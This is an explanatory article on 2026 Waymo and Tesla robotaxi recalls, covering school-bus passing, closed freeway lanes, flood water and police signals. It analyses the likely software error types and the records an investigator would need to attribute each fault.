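The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents. The two counts are not directly comparable because Waymo's includes only citations it traced to this fault.

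If nothing in the sensor data suggested that the bus was trying to move, the software's conclusion that the car was blocking it was a hallucination. The error also fits overgeneralisation, because the software applied the rule about making way for buses to a bus it should have waited for. Waymo's November update prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way, so the software may still sometimes reach the false conclusion without acting on it.

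The filing traces the fault to one release and to the function that predicts what other road users will do. In Waymo's published design, the decoder makes those predictions using input from both the VLM and the faster component, but the filing does not say which models the change affected. Engineers could narrow the fault down this much because the older feature had not caused the behaviour before the new release.

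### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

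These two reasons describe different faults. Suppose a car approaches a slow truck with a row of cones beside it. If the perception software does not recognise the cones as a closure, the planning software receives a scene with an open lane. That is context misalignment in the planner, even though the camera image shows the cones. If the perception software recognises the closure and the car still swerves into it to avoid the truck, the planner had the information it needed but weighed it badly. It may have overgeneralised the usual rule of moving away from the nearest hazard. The filing says that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures, but it does not break down the seven Bay Area cases by reason.

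Waymo's June software update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It also made changes to keep cars out of planned construction zones and allow more remote assistance. Freeway service resumed on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn, when Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, for which the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

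The new incidents show that the June update was not enough, but not whether recognition or priorities failed this time. Waymo changed both at once, so comparing incidents before and after the update cannot separate the two.

### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. TTNews places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

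The car had therefore neither missed the water nor hallucinated it. Overgeneralisation is plausible, because cars usually slow down for water on a road, but this flood required stopping. Replaying the approach with a shallow puddle instead of the flood would test this.

Context misalignment is also possible, because the sensors may have been unable to measure the water's depth. But the software had already classified the water as potentially impassable, and a careful driver would stop on that information alone. A hand-written rule with a badly chosen threshold could have produced the same behaviour without any error by a learned model. The filing does not distinguish these possibilities.

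On the same day, Waymo began restricting service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather controls and changes to its maps. This reduces how often the cars encounter floods but does not change how they respond to them. A month later, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended all service in San Antonio, Atlanta, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall report.

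### Police signals and emergency services

Waymo's second recall in November 2026 concerns traffic officers' hand signals. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), summarising the NHTSA notice, reports that a car might stop for an officer's signal but then fail to stay stopped. The recall applies to software that predates a 17 September update.

Of the incident types, this one has the closest link to the VLM, since Waymo had named police hand signals as a task for the VLM only weeks before that update. The reported description of the defect does not mention the VLM, however. The cars also stopped at first, so some part of the system had responded to the officer.

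Any of the three errors could explain what happened next. The model might have hallucinated a wave from the officer. The car might have overgeneralised the usual junction routine of stopping and then continuing. Or a passing truck might have hidden the officer, leaving the car with an incomplete view. Because the VLM is slow, its last hint could also have become outdated before a new one arrived, as with the delayed conveyor command in the factory example.

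Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a related incident on a California freeway, where a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling roadblock. In a rolling roadblock, a police car weaves across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. This looks like overgeneralisation, because overtaking a slower vehicle is normally fine, but the car may also have failed to recognise the police car.

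In July 2026, NHTSA warned robotaxi developers that a vehicle unable to interact safely with first responders endangers the public, and called them to meetings by the end of the month. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency service leaders described driverless fleets, Waymo's in particular, as "backsliding" and said that the cars often broke traffic rules and froze on active roads. The cause of a freeze is especially hard to determine from outside, because stopping is also a common fallback when a system is uncertain. The car may have misread the scene, or it may have correctly detected its own uncertainty and then stopped in a bad place.

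### A Tesla and a row of posts

In August 2026, a passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla Model Y robotaxi turning right into a corner that plastic posts had closed off to cars. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* reports that the car waited there for several seconds before driving out between two posts and hitting them. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* adds that before driving out, the car crept forward, backed up and crept forward again.

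Neither article reports an explanation from Tesla or a change to the software. Street images show that the posts had been there since at least February 2024, so the layout was not new. The car may have failed to detect the posts, or followed the path of an ordinary right turn despite them. Its hesitation suggests that the system eventually detected an obstacle, in which case it either kept going anyway or misjudged the gap. A video from the passenger seat is not enough to determine which of these happened.

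### The incidents in proportion

Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) compares more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025 with an average human driver covering the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 82% to 83% fewer crashes that caused any injury or set off an airbag. Rivers notes that by September 2026 the company's figure for serious crashes was 95%. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that the company has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

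These are the company's own figures, and they compare its cars with the average human driver. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it does not mean being safer than a careful driver. The totals also combine many software releases, so a fault introduced in one release, such as the school-bus behaviour, would barely change them.

More fundamentally, Waymo's crash figures leave out failures that don't cause a collision. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn closed-lane incidents, so neither affected the figures. The figures also leave out a car that delays an ambulance without a crash, even if someone dies as a result.

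The closed-lane incidents were also rare relative to the distance driven. Waymo's fleet covers "millions of miles a week". Even at 2 million a week, eleven incidents in 40 days would be about one per million miles. The rate on freeways was higher, because all eleven happened there and freeways account for part of that distance.

### What would allow attribution

All three recall filings leave the field "Description of the cause" blank, although two give some explanation elsewhere. A regulator does not necessarily need to know which model failed. NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation to establish the scope of the problem and find similar incidents, according to its letter, and keeping cars off freeways stops them from entering closed freeway lanes whatever the cause. Knowing which model failed matters more for predicting where the same fault will appear next and for judging whether a fix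 addresses it.

For the closed lanes, an investigator would need these records:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Did the sensors capture the cones? | Raw camera, lidar and radar data |
| Did the software recognise a closure? | Detected objects and road layout, with times |
| Did the VLM contribute? | Its output, the time of the image it used and the time the output arrived |
| Why did the car choose this path? | The alternative paths and their scores |
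| Did the validation layer object? | Its verdict and the rule it applied |
| Was the lane closed at that moment? | The road agency's closure log or another vehicle's camera |

Some of the VLM's contribution should be readable, because Tsui's diagram of the system includes "rationales" and text alongside numerical data. But a rationale that mentions an open lane would not show that the VLM caused the car to enter it, as the experiments with replaced explanations showed for other driving models. The investigator would have to rerun the recorded scene in a closed-loop simulator with the VLM's output removed or corrected. If the car then repeatedly stayed out of the closed lane, the VLM's output would have contributed to the error.

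Waymo's design limits even this test. The components exchange numerical representations that people can't read directly, and Waymo can train them together. A decoder may therefore depend on a quirk in the VLM's output that is harmless by itself, so that the fault comes from the combination. Waymo's system also produces readable objects and road features, which its engineers use for safety checks. If Waymo published these for each incident that led to a recall, along with the software version and the results of such reruns, outsiders could test the company's explanation.
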